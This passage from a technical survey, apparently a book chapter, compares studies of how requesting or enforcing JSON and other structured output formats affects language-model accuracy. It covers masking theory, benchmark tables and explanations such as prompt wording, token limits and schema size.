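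These reruns are good evidence that the drop to 7.6% came from a bad prompt. They are weaker evidence for Kurt's claim that masking improves performance. Last Letter has 150 questions, so a four-point gain is six questions, which could easily be chance. Beyond enforcing a format, Kurt's masks also required an answer of exactly four letters, which ruled out some wrong answers, such as those with three letters.

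Kurt's criticism of the JSON-mode prompt doesn't explain why Llama scored only 28.0% when Tam and colleagues asked for JSON without enforcing it. The same model scored 73% with Kurt's own JSON prompt, also without enforcement, so the wording of the prompt was probably the cause there too.

Dylan Castillo's independent rerun produced mixed results that did not clearly favor either side. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025), a benchmark for constrained decoders, reused Kurt's prompts and schemas for GSM8K and Shuffled Objects and revised the Last Letter prompt. With each engine it compared, the model solved some GSM8K problems that it missed with all the others, so the choice of engine can also affect which problems a model gets right.

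### The proof that a mask can't lower the score

Nguyen and colleagues formalized the argument for fair comparison as a theorem that applies once the model has finished reasoning and is about to write its final answer.

1. Hold the prompt and the reasoning text fixed. Let Y be the correct answer, made up of the tokens s₁ to sₙ.
2. Without a mask, the chance that the model writes Y is the product of the chances of its tokens, each given the text before it: P(Y) = p(s₁) × p(s₂) × … × p(sₙ).
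3. Assume that the schema allows Y. Each of its tokens is then legal when its turn comes, so the mask never blocks the way to Y.
4. By the formula for whole answers given earlier, the chance of Y under the mask is P(Y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ), where each Z is the share of probability on legal tokens at that step.
5. No Z is greater than one, so their product isn't either. Dividing by it leaves P(Y) the same or makes it larger.

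The chance of Y rises if the model put any probability on an illegal token along the way, and otherwise stays the same. A similar guarantee holds for greedy decoding, which Nguyen and colleagues used in most of their experiments. If picking the most likely token at every step already produces a legal answer, the mask only removes tokens that the model wouldn't have picked.

The algebra is correct, and critics of masking use the same formula to derive the distortion. But the guarantee depends on three conditions, each of which can fail in practice.

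One condition concerns scoring. Nguyen and colleagues count an answer as correct only if software can extract it in the expected format. Under that rule, the mask helped in the spider example by raising the probability of the digit "8" from 0.55 to 0.846. A human reader would also have accepted "eight", and the two forms already had a combined probability of 0.85 before masking, so the mask gained nothing by that reader's standard.

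Nguyen and colleagues apply their rule strictly. In one example, the model gives the right eight letters, "acnuisns", in a valid JSON object, but gets no credit because it wraps the object in a Markdown code fence (the backticks that mark off code). They concede that this may seem harsh, but reply that a developer who would accept the fence should write a schema that allows it.

The proof also requires the reasoning text to stay fixed. This condition holds when the model reasons freely and the mask applies only to the answer. When the reasoning is a field inside the JSON object, the mask also applies to the reasoning and can change it. The algebra would still work if the reasoning and answer were treated as one string, but then a stray quotation mark in the reasoning would make the whole response count as a failure, however good the answer. Either way, the theorem compares masked JSON with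 unmasked JSON, so it doesn't show whether prose would have been better than both.

Finally, the schema has to allow the right answer. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on a small scale by asking four Qwen models to classify film reviews as "Positive" or "Negative". A mask that allowed only those two words changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points, because the models were already complying. When they blocked both words and allowed only substitutes such as "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing", accuracy fell by between 5.6 and 9.2 points, even though the substitutes could express the same judgments. A schema that leaves out "I don't know" has the same problem whenever that is the right answer.

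### Why both sides can be right

The earlier example with openings A and B, in which the model usually reaches a valid ending after B but rarely after A, shows how the theorem and the distortion argument fit together. Suppose that every valid answer beginning with B is right and every answer beginning with A is wrong. Out of 100 answers, the results are:

| Method | Right | Valid but wrong | Invalid |
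|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt without a mask | 36 | 6 | 58 |
| One attempt with a mask | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Repeated attempts without a mask until one is valid | 86 | 14 | 0 |

Nguyen and colleagues compare masking with a single unconstrained attempt, and masking scores higher, 40 to 36, as their theorem guarantees. Critics instead compare it with discarding invalid outputs, which scores 86 to masking's 40.

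The theorem guarantees that right answers don't become rarer, but it doesn't limit how many wrong ones the mask adds. In this example the mask replaces 58 invalid outputs with 4 right answers and 54 wrong ones. A program can detect an invalid output and retry, which here takes 2.4 attempts on average to get a valid one, but it can't detect the 54 wrong answers. Retrying is realistic only when the model produces valid output fairly often. In the database test described earlier, only 2 of 500 unconstrained attempts fitted the grammar, so a developer would almost have to use a mask or something like it.

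The theorem also helps find errors in experiments. If turning on a mask lowers accuracy when both runs use the same prompt and strict scoring, then the schema must have excluded correct answers or the software must have done something other than block illegal tokens. Ray's calendar task is an example.

### Format, validity and reasoning constraints

Nguyen and colleagues tested their argument on eleven open-weight models, all with extended thinking turned off. Ten models, with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters, solved the tasks. The eleventh, Qwen3 32B, only extracted answers in two-pass generation. The tasks were GSM8K, Last Letter, a harder version of Last Letter with eight names instead of four, and AIME 2026, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians.

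They distinguish three kinds of constraint by what the mask removes. A format constraint enforces only structure, such as a JSON object whose answer field can hold any string. A validity constraint also enforces what the developer knows about possible answers, such as that a Last Letter answer must have exactly four letters or that an AIME answer must be an integer from 0 to 999. A reasoning constraint controls how the model reasons, for instance by forcing it to begin with a set phrase.

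The table gives Last Letter accuracy for six of the models. Each model reasoned in free prose and then answered in JSON, and the mask applied only to the JSON. Some of the same researchers had developed this method earlier.

| Model | No mask | Format constraint | Format and validity constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.6% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42.5% | 42.6% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 54.2% | 55.0% | 65.2% |
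| Qwen3.5 2B | 50.1% | 63.0% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 87.6% | 87.6% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 93.9% | 94.7% | 95.7% |

The format constraint did almost nothing for most models because they already followed the format. The exception was Qwen3.5 2B, which often didn't. The validity constraint helped every model in the table, most of all Llama, which gained 17.4 percentage points.

The printed responses show where these gains come from. In one, the model correctly lists the last letters as o, y, a and a, but answers "oya". A mask that requires four letters forces it to add the missing letter and write "oyaa". In another, the model puts spaces between the letters, which an exact comparison marks wrong, and the mask prevents the spaces. On GSM8K, the constraint mostly turned answers such as 28.00 into 28.

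The validity constraint thus fixed errors in copying an answer that the model had already worked out. Accuracy also rose to 68.7%, most of the same gain, when Qwen3 32B extracted the answers from Llama's reasoning with no mask. The mask takes much less compute than a second call to a larger model, but a developer can use it only where the task reveals something about the answer in advance.

Results were very different when the model had to reason inside a JSON field. Without a mask, only 0.2% of Gemma 2 9B's responses parsed, and it scored 0% on GSM8K. With a mask, it scored 86.7%. Nguyen and colleagues trace such failures to code fences and to models that reasoned in prose before writing the JSON. They score both as failures, so their figures can't show whether the mask made the reasoning worse.

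Even with the mask on, nine of the ten models did better on Last Letter when they reasoned freely than when they reasoned inside JSON. Llama scored 71.0% when it reasoned freely and 2.0% when it reasoned in a JSON field. Nguyen and colleagues, in agreement with Lee and colleagues, attribute the gap to differences between the two methods' prompts.

Reasoning constraints gave mixed results, as the theory predicts, because a mask that forces a certain kind of reasoning may exclude good reasoning along with bad. Nguyen and colleagues forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step". On GSM8K, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5 2B from 74.9% to 77.4% and made little difference to the larger models. On AIME 2026, three of four models gained between 1.1 and 2.4 points, while Qwen3.5 4B fell from 62.2% to 55.6%. That loss is about two of the 30 problems on average, and scores varied by almost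 as much from run to run.

### A statistical test that found little effect

In *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked whether the gaps between formats are real effects or noise. They gave GPT-4o eight tasks and always requested the reasoning and then the answer, whether in prose, JSON, XML or YAML. They also varied the instructions by replacing the model's standard role, such as a math teacher, with that of a chef, detective, judge or artist.

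They tested the effect of the format on the questions that the model got right in one format and wrong in the other. If the format makes no difference, the model should have got about half of these questions right in each format. They combined the results across the five roles, ran a similar test for the effect of the role, and then sorted each case into one of five causal patterns, such as "only the format matters" or "neither matters". They found no causal effect of the format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

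That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because Yuan and colleagues counted each of the 24 combinations of task and format twice, once with a 5% threshold for statistical significance and once with a 10% threshold. Format had a significant effect in two combinations at the 5% threshold and in three at the 10% threshold. If format never mattered, chance alone would produce about one and two, respectively. One of the significant effects was an improvement, with YAML raising accuracy on Last Letter from 94.0% to 97.7%.

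However, the test could have missed real effects, because most of the tasks had 200 questions or fewer. On the smallest, which had 40, JSON scored 33% and prose 25%, and the difference was not significant. On three other tasks GPT-4o got at least 94% right in prose, so the questions may have been too easy to reveal a modest handicap. The test would probably have detected losses as large as those Tam and colleagues reported, but it could have missed a loss of two or three points.

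The study also provides little evidence about masks, because its main experiments requested formats without enforcing them. In a supplementary test, GPT-4o answered through function calls. Format had a significant effect on one of eight tasks, again Last Letter, and the formatted answers were again better. The function definition Yuan and colleagues print doesn't turn on strict mode, so OpenAI may not have enforced the schema in that test either.

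Some other models were more sensitive. On Shuffled Objects, GPT-4.1 fell from 98.5% in prose to 85.9% in JSON, while o3, a model that uses extended thinking, was unaffected. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 84.1% to 60.3% when asked for JSON, counting only questions on which it followed the requested format every time. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites the GPT-4o result as a sign that other factors may explain earlier reports of harm. It also finds that the same prompting technique can be neutral for strong models and very harmful for weak ones, and Yuan and colleagues' figures fit that pattern. Constrained decoding can't have caused the losses they measured, because they applied no mask in these tests.

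### Translating sentences into logic

Constraints help most clearly when the model must write in a formal language it knows imperfectly. In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Makes Large Language Models Better Logical Parsers*, Raspanti, Ozcelebi and Holenderski (2025) had models translate word problems into formulas, which separate software then solved. A solver can't use a formula with a syntax error, so the scoring rule in Nguyen and colleagues' proof suits this task.

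The experiments covered 13 models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. On FOLIO, a set of 204 logic problems, a grammar raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 23% to 51% when the prompt contained no worked examples. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of translations that the solver could run rose from 9% to 78%, and accuracy rose from 5% to 28%. Worked examples provided some of the same benefit as the grammar. With five examples in the prompt, Gemma scored 50% without the grammar and 51% with it.

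Some larger models did worse with the grammar. On arithmetic problems with five examples, Qwen2.5 14B fell from 56% to 36%, although the solver could run at least 96% of its translations in both conditions. Raspanti and colleagues suggest that masking distorted the model's probabilities. Distortion can't be the whole explanation, because a mask never lowers the probability of an output that the grammar allows. If the prompts were the same, at least 20 of the 56 points must have come from translations that the solver accepted but the grammar would have blocked.

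The printed grammar makes this plausible. It requires a space on each side of every operator, allows only lowercase letters in variable names, and has no way to write a negative number. It therefore rejects a correct formula such as `3*x`, though the solver can read it. The grammar seems to exclude right answers, and a looser one might well have removed the loss.

Researchers met the same problem before chatbots were common. *BenchCLAMP* (2022), a benchmark for turning sentences into formal representations, reports that constraints improved fine-tuned models by 2.7% on average when there was little training data and by less than 1% when there was plenty. Constraints lowered scores in some settings, which the paper attributes to grammars that didn't cover everything in the test questions. *GRAMMAR-LLM* (Tuccio, Bulla and colleagues, 2025) reports that grammars improved results in hierarchical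 classification, sign language translation and semantic parsing, including for models already fine-tuned on the task.

### Right answers that no program can read

Small models often solve a problem and then give the answer in a format that software rejects. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (Galeone, Ettorre et al., 2026) measures how often this happens with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and reports the share of answers that are both correct and in valid JSON with the required fields. The researchers work for a company, Alomana, and built a tool that competes with constrained decoding by rewriting the prompt until the model follows the format.

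With no formatting instructions, the models solved between 77% and 85% of GSM8K problems, but none of the answers was usable because the prompt hadn't asked for JSON. Asking for JSON made 74% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers right and usable, but still 0% of Gemma 2 9B's, because Gemma put every JSON object in a code fence. With a mask and no instructions, between 15% and 52% of answers were right and usable, depending on the model. With the rewritten prompts and no mask, between 84% and 87% were.

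Nguyen and colleagues also tested Gemma 2 9B on GSM8K, so the two sets of results can be compared. Small gaps between the rows are meaningless because the exact prompts differed.

| Prompt | Mask | Right and usable | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the JSON | No | 0% | Both |
| Doesn't mention JSON | Yes | 15.3% | Galeone and colleagues |
| Describes the JSON | Yes | 86.7% | Nguyen and colleagues |
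| Rewritten by the tool | No | 87.4% | Galeone and colleagues |

Gemma needed both the description and the mask, or a much better description. Galeone and colleagues also extracted the answers from Gemma's code fences and found that 88.4% were correct. The model could do the arithmetic, and a few lines of code to strip the fences would have helped as much as the mask did.

Galeone and colleagues also used unequal prompts in their own experiment, where masks scored low. When they combined a mask with their simple prompt, they left out the formatting instructions because they expected the grammar to handle the format. Qwen's score fell from 74.3% with the full prompt and no mask to 46.9% with the mask and the shortened prompt. With a mask and no instructions at all, more than half of Gemma's outputs were exact duplicates. Constrained decoding also made responses 3.6 to 8.2 times slower in their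 setup.

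## The case that the request for a format does the harm

A request for JSON changes the model's task before the decoder blocks any tokens. The model has to fit its reasoning and answer into named fields, which may change how it reasons. If most of the lost accuracy comes from this, a better decoder can recover little of it. Lee and colleagues provide the main evidence for this view. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Hengxin Fan agrees that the request can do harm, but argues that how much depends on how demanding the schema is and on the model's spare capacity. The two studies report very different results for the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

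### The same prompt with and without a mask

Lee and colleagues tested ten models. Six were open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters: Qwen3 in two sizes, OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 3.1 32B, SmolLM3 3B and Nemotron 3 Nano. The other four, GPT-5 nano, GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, are available only through an API. The tasks were competition mathematics (MATH-500), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and open-ended writing (WritingBench). The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, a markup language for scientific documents. On the mathematics task, each format had only two parts, the reasoning and then the answer, so the models had room to work through the problem.

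Lee and colleagues requested the format in three ways, showing the model the grammar, two worked examples, or both. They ran each prompt with and without a mask, so any difference within a pair comes from the mask. The difference between answers in prose and unmasked answers to the format request measures the effect of the request.

They counted a right answer as right even if it broke the format. On MATH-500, though, their original scoring program missed many right answers wrapped in markup. When they replaced it with a language model that checked whether two answers were mathematically equivalent, the average loss on that task shrank from 10.1 points to 6.6, so about a third of the apparent harm had been a scoring error.

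With the fullest prompt and extended thinking off, the request alone lowered the open-weight models' accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Lee and colleagues also tested each of the 72 combinations of model, reasoning task and format separately, and found a statistically significant effect in 39. The request alone had an effect in 36 of those. The mask contributed in 15 and was the only cause in 3. About four of 72 such tests would be significant by chance, so the mask probably does some harm, but less than the request and less often.

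In this experiment, the mask raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2% across all three versions of the prompt, while accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. Accuracy in prose was 61.5%. If blocking tokens were the main cause of the loss, accuracy should have fallen by far more than 1.6 points when the mask fixed the format of more than a third of all outputs. This limits how much accuracy developers could recover with grammar-aligned decoding, which corrects the mask's distortion. Developers whose software needs valid output are also much better off with the mask, since nearly half the outputs were unusable without it.

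Richer instructions didn't remove the loss, and no format was consistently the worst. In *Lost in Formatting*, Ravikumar, Ibrahim and Batista-Navarro (2026) also found no clear ranking of formats in more than 280 experiments on models fine-tuned to extract information from text. Changing only the output format sometimes shifted a model's F1 score, which combines the completeness and accuracy of its extractions, by over 40%.

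### Where the mask cost more

The averages hide large differences between models. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 when Lee and colleagues asked for JSON, averaged over the three versions of the prompt.

| Model | Prose | JSON requested | JSON requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 84.4% | 77.6% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.0% | 74.9% | 68.4% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 91.4% | 86.7% | 87.5% |
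| OLMo 3 7B | 90.5% | 84.2% | 80.7% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 67.4% | 55.5% | 44.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 71.7% | 70.7% | 70.8% |

Here the request lowered scores by 6.6 points on average and the mask lowered them by another 4.3, so the mask accounts for about two fifths of the loss. For SmolLM3 it accounts for nearly half. The request is still the larger cause, but a developer who uses JSON for mathematical work can't use the 1.6-point average to dismiss the mask's effect.

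Some of the mask's harm may come from the particular grammars used. The XML grammar for MATH-500 banned the characters `<` and `>` inside the reasoning, where a model might need them to write an inequality. OLMo 3.1 32B lost 4.1 points on this task when asked for XML and 12.0 when the grammar was enforced. Repeating the test with a grammar that allows inequalities would show whether the ban contributed.

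GPT-5.4 nano had the most extreme result. It scored 88.9% on MATH-500 in prose and lost only 2.7 points when asked for XML, but enforcing the XML grammar cut its score to 29.5%. Because the request alone had so little effect, this loss came from the mask. The model's answers shrank from 130–200 tokens to 50–90, and it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." The older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% with the same prompt and mask. Enforced JSON did not hurt GPT-5.4 nano on this task, and Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained it to write structured output mainly in JSON.

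*Inference for Reasoning Models* reaches the opposite conclusion about the usual cause, though both studies tested Qwen3 8B. On 200 GSM8K problems, asking for JSON raised the model's accuracy from 90.9% to 95.1%, and enforcing JSON lowered it to 93.9%. On the harder MATH-500, asking for JSON lowered accuracy by 9.1 points and enforcing it lowered accuracy by 6.5. Asking for a format can therefore help on one mathematics test and hurt on another, so neither study can settle the cause for models in general.

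A token limit can easily distort such comparisons. In an early run for the same book, Qwen3 8B scored only 27.2% in prose because extended thinking was on by mistake and the model ran out of tokens before answering.

### Shorter answers and flipped answers

Lee and colleagues attribute the loss to format requests changing the length of a model's visible reasoning. They compared about 110,000 pairs of answers, each with one prose answer and one formatted answer to the same question. The formatted answer was shorter in 71% of the pairs, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Among questions the model got right in prose, the formatted answer was wrong least often when the two answers were about the same length. It was wrong more than 40% of the time where the format had shortened or lengthened the answer most, and the pattern was nearly identical with and without the mask.

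Without a mask, the overall flip rate is 24.1%, but accuracy falls by only about four points because most of the flips cancel out. If the models got 61.5% of questions right in prose and then lost 24.1% of those, they lost about 15 points. They must then have gained about 11 points on questions they had missed in prose. Sampling also adds variation, so two prose answers to the same question would sometimes disagree. With only one answer per question, the experiment can't separate that variation from the effect of the format.

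The link with length is also only a correlation. A hard question may make an answer's length unpredictable and its result unreliable without one causing the other. Less reasoning also doesn't always mean lower accuracy. *Brief Is Better* (2026), a study of function calling, found that accuracy peaked with a budget of 32 reasoning tokens and collapsed with long reasoning. The collapse remained when the prompt repeated the format instruction just before the answer, so it wasn't simply due to the instruction being too far back in the text. But choosing a function takes fewer steps than solving a competition problem, so a budget that suits function calling may be far too small for competition problems.

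In a few cases, the format improved the reasoning. On ZebraLogic, 16% of OLMo 3.1 32B's prose answers were guesses with no reasoning, and a required reasoning field prevented this. Nemotron 3 Nano tended to begin its prose answers by filling in a table of the puzzle's solution before it had worked through the clues. JSON made it go through the clues in order. Whether a format helps or hurts depends partly on what the model would have written without it.

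### Separating the reasoning from the format

If a model reasons worse while formatting, it should do better when it can finish reasoning beforehand. Lee and colleagues tested this with two-pass generation, in which the first prompt didn't mention the format, and with extended thinking. Compared with formatting in a single pass, two-pass generation significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations and worsened it in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. Extended thinking improved accuracy in 43 combinations and worsened it in 11, with an average gain of 9.2 points.

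Extended thinking succeeded even though the format request was in the prompt the whole time, so the request's mere presence can't be what lowers accuracy. Accuracy seems to depend on whether the model has already worked out the answer when it starts writing in the format. The thinking text looked much the same with or without a format request. Questions that needed long thinking in prose also needed it in JSON, and at most 3% of the sentences in the thinking text mentioned the format.

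Nguyen and colleagues found something similar when they kept the reasoning text fixed and changed only the format of the final answer. On the Last Letter task without a mask, all six models compared scored between 2.7 and 6.6 points higher when answering in JSON than in plain text. Writing the result as JSON seems harmless once a model has done its reasoning.

The 9.2-point gain from extended thinking overstates how much of the format tax it recovers, because thinking also improves prose answers. Qwen3 32B's prose score on MATH-500 rose from 84.4% to 93.7% with thinking on. A fairer test compares formatted and prose answers when both follow thinking. In that test, the model's average gap was about one point or less on each of the three reasoning tasks.

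OLMo 3 7B is a less convincing example of recovery. Its formatted answers scored close to its prose answers with thinking on, but thinking had lowered the prose score on GPQA from 43.3% to 31.8%, probably because the reasoning often used up the limit of 8,192 tokens.

Two-pass generation can also fail when the model converts its prose answer to the required format. When Qwen3 8B had to convert its ZebraLogic answers to LaTeX given only a grammar, it scored 36.3 points lower than in prose. Adding two worked examples removed the loss. In other cases the second call did more than reformat. OLMo 3.1 32B, for example, averaged 8 points above its own prose score on GPQA, possibly because the second call picked an option when the prose answer hadn't clearly named one.

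Neither method worked as well for writing. When Lee and colleagues asked for LaTeX documents, Qwen3 8B's quality score fell by 13.7 points from 51.5%. Because a language model did the grading, they also had it grade the text with the markup removed, which still scored 10.1 points below prose. Two-pass generation reduced the loss in the finished document to 6.1 points. Thinking didn't close the gap, and slightly widened it for Qwen3 32B. An essay can lose quality in every sentence the model rewrites during conversion, while a mathematics answer only needs to keep its final number.

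### A longer schema and a prose control

Lee and colleagues' prose prompt contained only the task, while their format prompts added a grammar, examples or both, so part of the loss might come from the longer instructions. Fan tested this with a prose prompt with the same requirements as the JSON prompt.

The JSON prompt in Fan's experiment is 1,774 characters long. It tells the model to restate the problem, estimate its difficulty, list the known and unknown values, and describe a strategy and its pitfalls. The model must then give the inputs, result, unit and a check for every step, and verify the whole solution at the end. The detailed prose prompt asks for nearly the same content under plain headings. A third prompt, of 82 characters, only asks the model to think step by step and give a number. Nothing enforced the format in these runs. The table gives average accuracy over three runs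 on 100 problems from the hardest level of the MATH dataset.

| Model | Short prose prompt | Detailed prose prompt | Detailed JSON prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

GPT-4o mini lost 28 points. The detailed demands account for about 9, and putting the response in JSON accounts for the other 19. Its JSON answers never reached the token limit, and quadrupling the limit raised its score only from 34% to 36%. They were also longer than its prose answers, at 852 tokens compared with 752, so shorter answers can't explain the drop. The model may still have spent fewer tokens on the mathematics and more on filling in fields.

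Fan calls the cause capacity competition. On this account, the process that generates the reasoning also has to keep track of brackets, quotation marks and required fields, and a model near the limit of its ability can't do both well. On easy GSM8K problems, all four models in the main experiment scored within four points of their prose accuracy when they used JSON. On the hard problems, GPT-4o mini scored 59.0% in prose and, in the same batch, 58.3% in JSON with one reasoning field and one answer field. Its score fell as the schema grew, to 47.1% with a list of steps and 36.3% with the full schema.

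The results for Claude are harder to explain this way, however. Haiku and Sonnet did about equally well in prose, but only Haiku lost accuracy in JSON. Fan infers that Sonnet had more capacity to spare, because it used a median of 94 tokens on problems that both models solved, compared with Haiku's 665. But Sonnet's score with the full schema fell from 93% in the original batch to 60% and 63% in two later runs. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how Anthropic was serving the model and keeps the original figure. Sonnet's scores with prose and shorter schemas stayed stable, though, so a change in the service would have had to affect only the longest schema. Until someone explains the later runs, Sonnet's results are weak evidence that strong models can use any format without losing accuracy.

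### Forced function calls and delayed formatting

Fan also tested GPT-4o mini on the same hard problems using the methods that developers use in practice. It scored 60% in prose, 51% in OpenAI's JSON mode, 34% with the full JSON prompt and 10% with a forced function call. The nine-point drop in JSON mode wasn't statistically significant.

Under the forced call, the model had no room to reason before it filled in the arguments, and this probably caused most of the collapse, rather than JSON syntax. GPT-4o fell almost as far, to 17%, when a prompt asked for a JSON object containing only the answer, but it scored 58.7% when the object also had a reasoning field. Making the function call optional also prevented the collapse, with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini both scoring 57%. GPT-4o mini called the function on only 8 of 100 problems, while GPT-4o wrote ordinary text alongside its call on 70 of 100.

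In another test, the prompt told the model to solve the problem in ordinary language and then reformat the solution as JSON in the same response. This raised Haiku's accuracy from 54.3% to 82.0% and GPT-4o mini's from 37.4% to 56.7%. Fan counts these gains as recovering 80% and 87% of the lost accuracy, respectively.

These figures overstate the effect of the delay, because the JSON object in the delayed prompt was also much smaller. It had a restatement of the problem, a list of steps and an answer, so it was closer in size to the medium schema in the earlier comparison. Haiku scored 86.0% with that medium schema and no delay, higher than with delayed formatting, so the smaller schema could explain its whole recovery. GPT-4o mini scored only 47.1% with the medium schema, so the delay may have added as much as ten points for that model.

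### Two results for Claude Haiku 4.5

Lee and colleagues found no loss when they asked Haiku 4.5 for JSON, but Fan found a loss of 36 points. The experiments differed in schema size, token limit and problem difficulty, and Fan's additional tests make it possible to separate the effects of these differences.

| Study | Schema | Token limit | Prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Reasoning and answer | 8,192 | 91.8% | 92.9% |
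| Fan | Reasoning and answer | 2,048 | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| Fan | Full schema | 2,048 | 88.7% | 52.5% |
| Fan | Full schema | 4,096 | 88.7% | 81.7% |
| Fan | Full schema | 8,192 | 88.7% | 84.0% |

Most of the conflict comes from combining the full schema with a low token limit. With the full schema, 49% of Haiku's answers hit the limit of 2,048 tokens, and nearly all of those were wrong. When the limit was 8,192 tokens, only 2% hit it, and the loss shrank from 36.2 points to 4.7. With the two-field schema, Haiku lost nothing even at the lower limit. A developer who sets a low limit can still see the full 36-point loss, but most of it comes from unfinished answers rather than worse reasoning.

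Problem difficulty explains little of the conflict. Fan used only the hardest level of the MATH dataset, while MATH-500 mixes all levels, but Haiku handled the two-field schema well on the hard problems too. GPQA was also difficult for Haiku, which got only 60.1% right in prose, yet it gained two points when Lee and colleagues asked for JSON.

The remaining 4.7 points may not come from the format either. Haiku scored 80.7% with the detailed prose prompt, lower than its 84.0% with the full JSON schema and the higher token limit. Fan doesn't report a score for detailed prose at that limit, so the demands themselves could account for all the remaining loss.

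A single larger experiment could distinguish between the explanations. It would give Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini and an open-weight model such as Qwen3 8B the same problems at several levels of difficulty. It would test each model with both the two-part request and the full list of demands, in prose, unenforced JSON and enforced JSON. It would run each condition several times, with a token limit high enough that almost no answer reached it.

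If Lee and colleagues are right, Qwen3 8B should lose accuracy even with the two-field schema, and the request should cause more of the loss than the mask. If Fan is right, the gap between JSON and equally detailed prose should widen as the schema grows, and it should appear only on problems near the limit of what a model can solve. If detailed prose did as badly as detailed JSON, the loss would come from the length of the demands, and the choice of format would hardly matter.

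### Are frontier models immune?

Three of the four API models tested by Lee and colleagues lost no accuracy on average when asked for a format. Haiku 4.5 gained 1.2 points across the reasoning tasks, and GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast each gained 2.5. GPT-5 nano, the oldest OpenAI model tested, lost 5.2. The gains were largest on ZebraLogic, where GPT-5.4 nano improved by 13.5 points with JSON. Lee and colleagues also read samples of the questions that GPT-5.4 nano and Grok got right only with a format. Most of the errors in the prose answers were real mistakes in reasoning, so the scoring hadn't produced these gains.

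These results show that a format tax isn't inevitable, but they don't show why these models resist it. The companies may have trained them specifically on structured output, or the resistance may come from their training more generally. All four models are also small or inexpensive, so they are a poor sample of frontier models.

Fan tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, on 133 AIME problems from 2020 to 2024. It scored 96.2% in prose and 91.0% in JSON, a difference of seven problems. Ten problems went from right to wrong and three from wrong to right, which could be chance (p = 0.09). On GPQA Diamond, the model scored 4.0 points lower in JSON, which was also not significant. The two results combined are significant (p = 0.02), but Fan decided to combine them after seeing the data. With extended thinking on, the model's JSON score on AIME rose to 94.7%, and the loss shrank to 2.3 points.

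On 500 mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, Opus 4.7 scored almost the same in JSON as in prose. In JSON it missed 41 questions that it had answered correctly in prose, and correctly answered 40 that it had missed. Fan attributes this to a floor effect, meaning that the format can't matter much when the model fails most questions anyway. But Opus answered 144 questions (28.8%) correctly in prose, so it had plenty of right answers to lose. Anyone who predicts harm near the limit of a model's ability should specify in advance where that limit lies. The evidence is enough to reject the claim that Lee and colleagues have shown frontier models to be immune, but not enough to establish a loss of around five points for Opus 4.7.

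Tests on newer models show no sign of a large loss, though they measure something slightly different. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Ang Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models choose correctly between acting on a request, asking a question and proposing to relax a constraint. They gave each model the same 2,160 tasks with three sets of output requirements.

| Model | Original prompt | Explicit JSON requirements | JSON requirements plus evidence |
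|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 94.6% | 97.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.7% | 90.6% | 94.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.1% | 95.8% | 97.0% |

The figures are the share of correct decisions. More demanding output requirements improved the decisions of all three models, whereas a more demanding schema had lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy in Fan's experiment. Better JSON syntax doesn't explain the improvement, since software could already read every GPT-6 Astra response under the original prompt. The extra fields specified what a complete answer had to contain, and the evidence fields required the models to work out which actions were acceptable in each case. But some of the original prompts already requested structured output, so the comparison can't show what these models would have scored in prose.

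*Prove What You Can* (2026) tested a long schema on five small API models, including DeepSeek V4 Flash and Grok 4.3. The models had to judge whether a conclusion follows logically from a text, and each goal, derivation and verdict in the schema began with a free-text reasoning field. With the schema, the models scored within 0.1 points of ordinary step-by-step reasoning on one dataset and 0.4 to 1.4 points higher on the others. Only 34 of 4,085 responses needed a second attempt because software couldn't read them. The step-by-step answers also had a two-field format, so the result shows that these models did about as well or better with a long schema that left room for reasoning as with a short one.

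## Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

Researchers disagree about why formats lower accuracy, but most recommend letting the model reason in its own way and formatting the answer afterwards. This recovered much of the lost accuracy in both Lee and colleagues' work and *Capacity, Not Format*, and Li and colleagues used the same approach to restore tool calls.

Each camp has its own reason to expect reasoning first to help. If the mask does the harm, finished reasoning in the context makes the formatted answer more predictable, so the mask has less to block. If the harm comes from unfair comparisons, reasoning first limits the mask to the answer, where it can't lower a strictly scored result. If asking for a format does the harm, the model can finish the problem before it has any fields to fill in. The remedy's success therefore doesn't show which camp is right, but the cases where it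 works badly help narrow down the cause.

### One equation under three schemas

In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy and colleagues use the equation 3(2x − 1) = 81 to show how a mask can lead to a wrong answer. Dividing by 3 gives 2x − 1 = 27, adding 1 gives 2x = 28, and halving gives the correct answer, x = 14.

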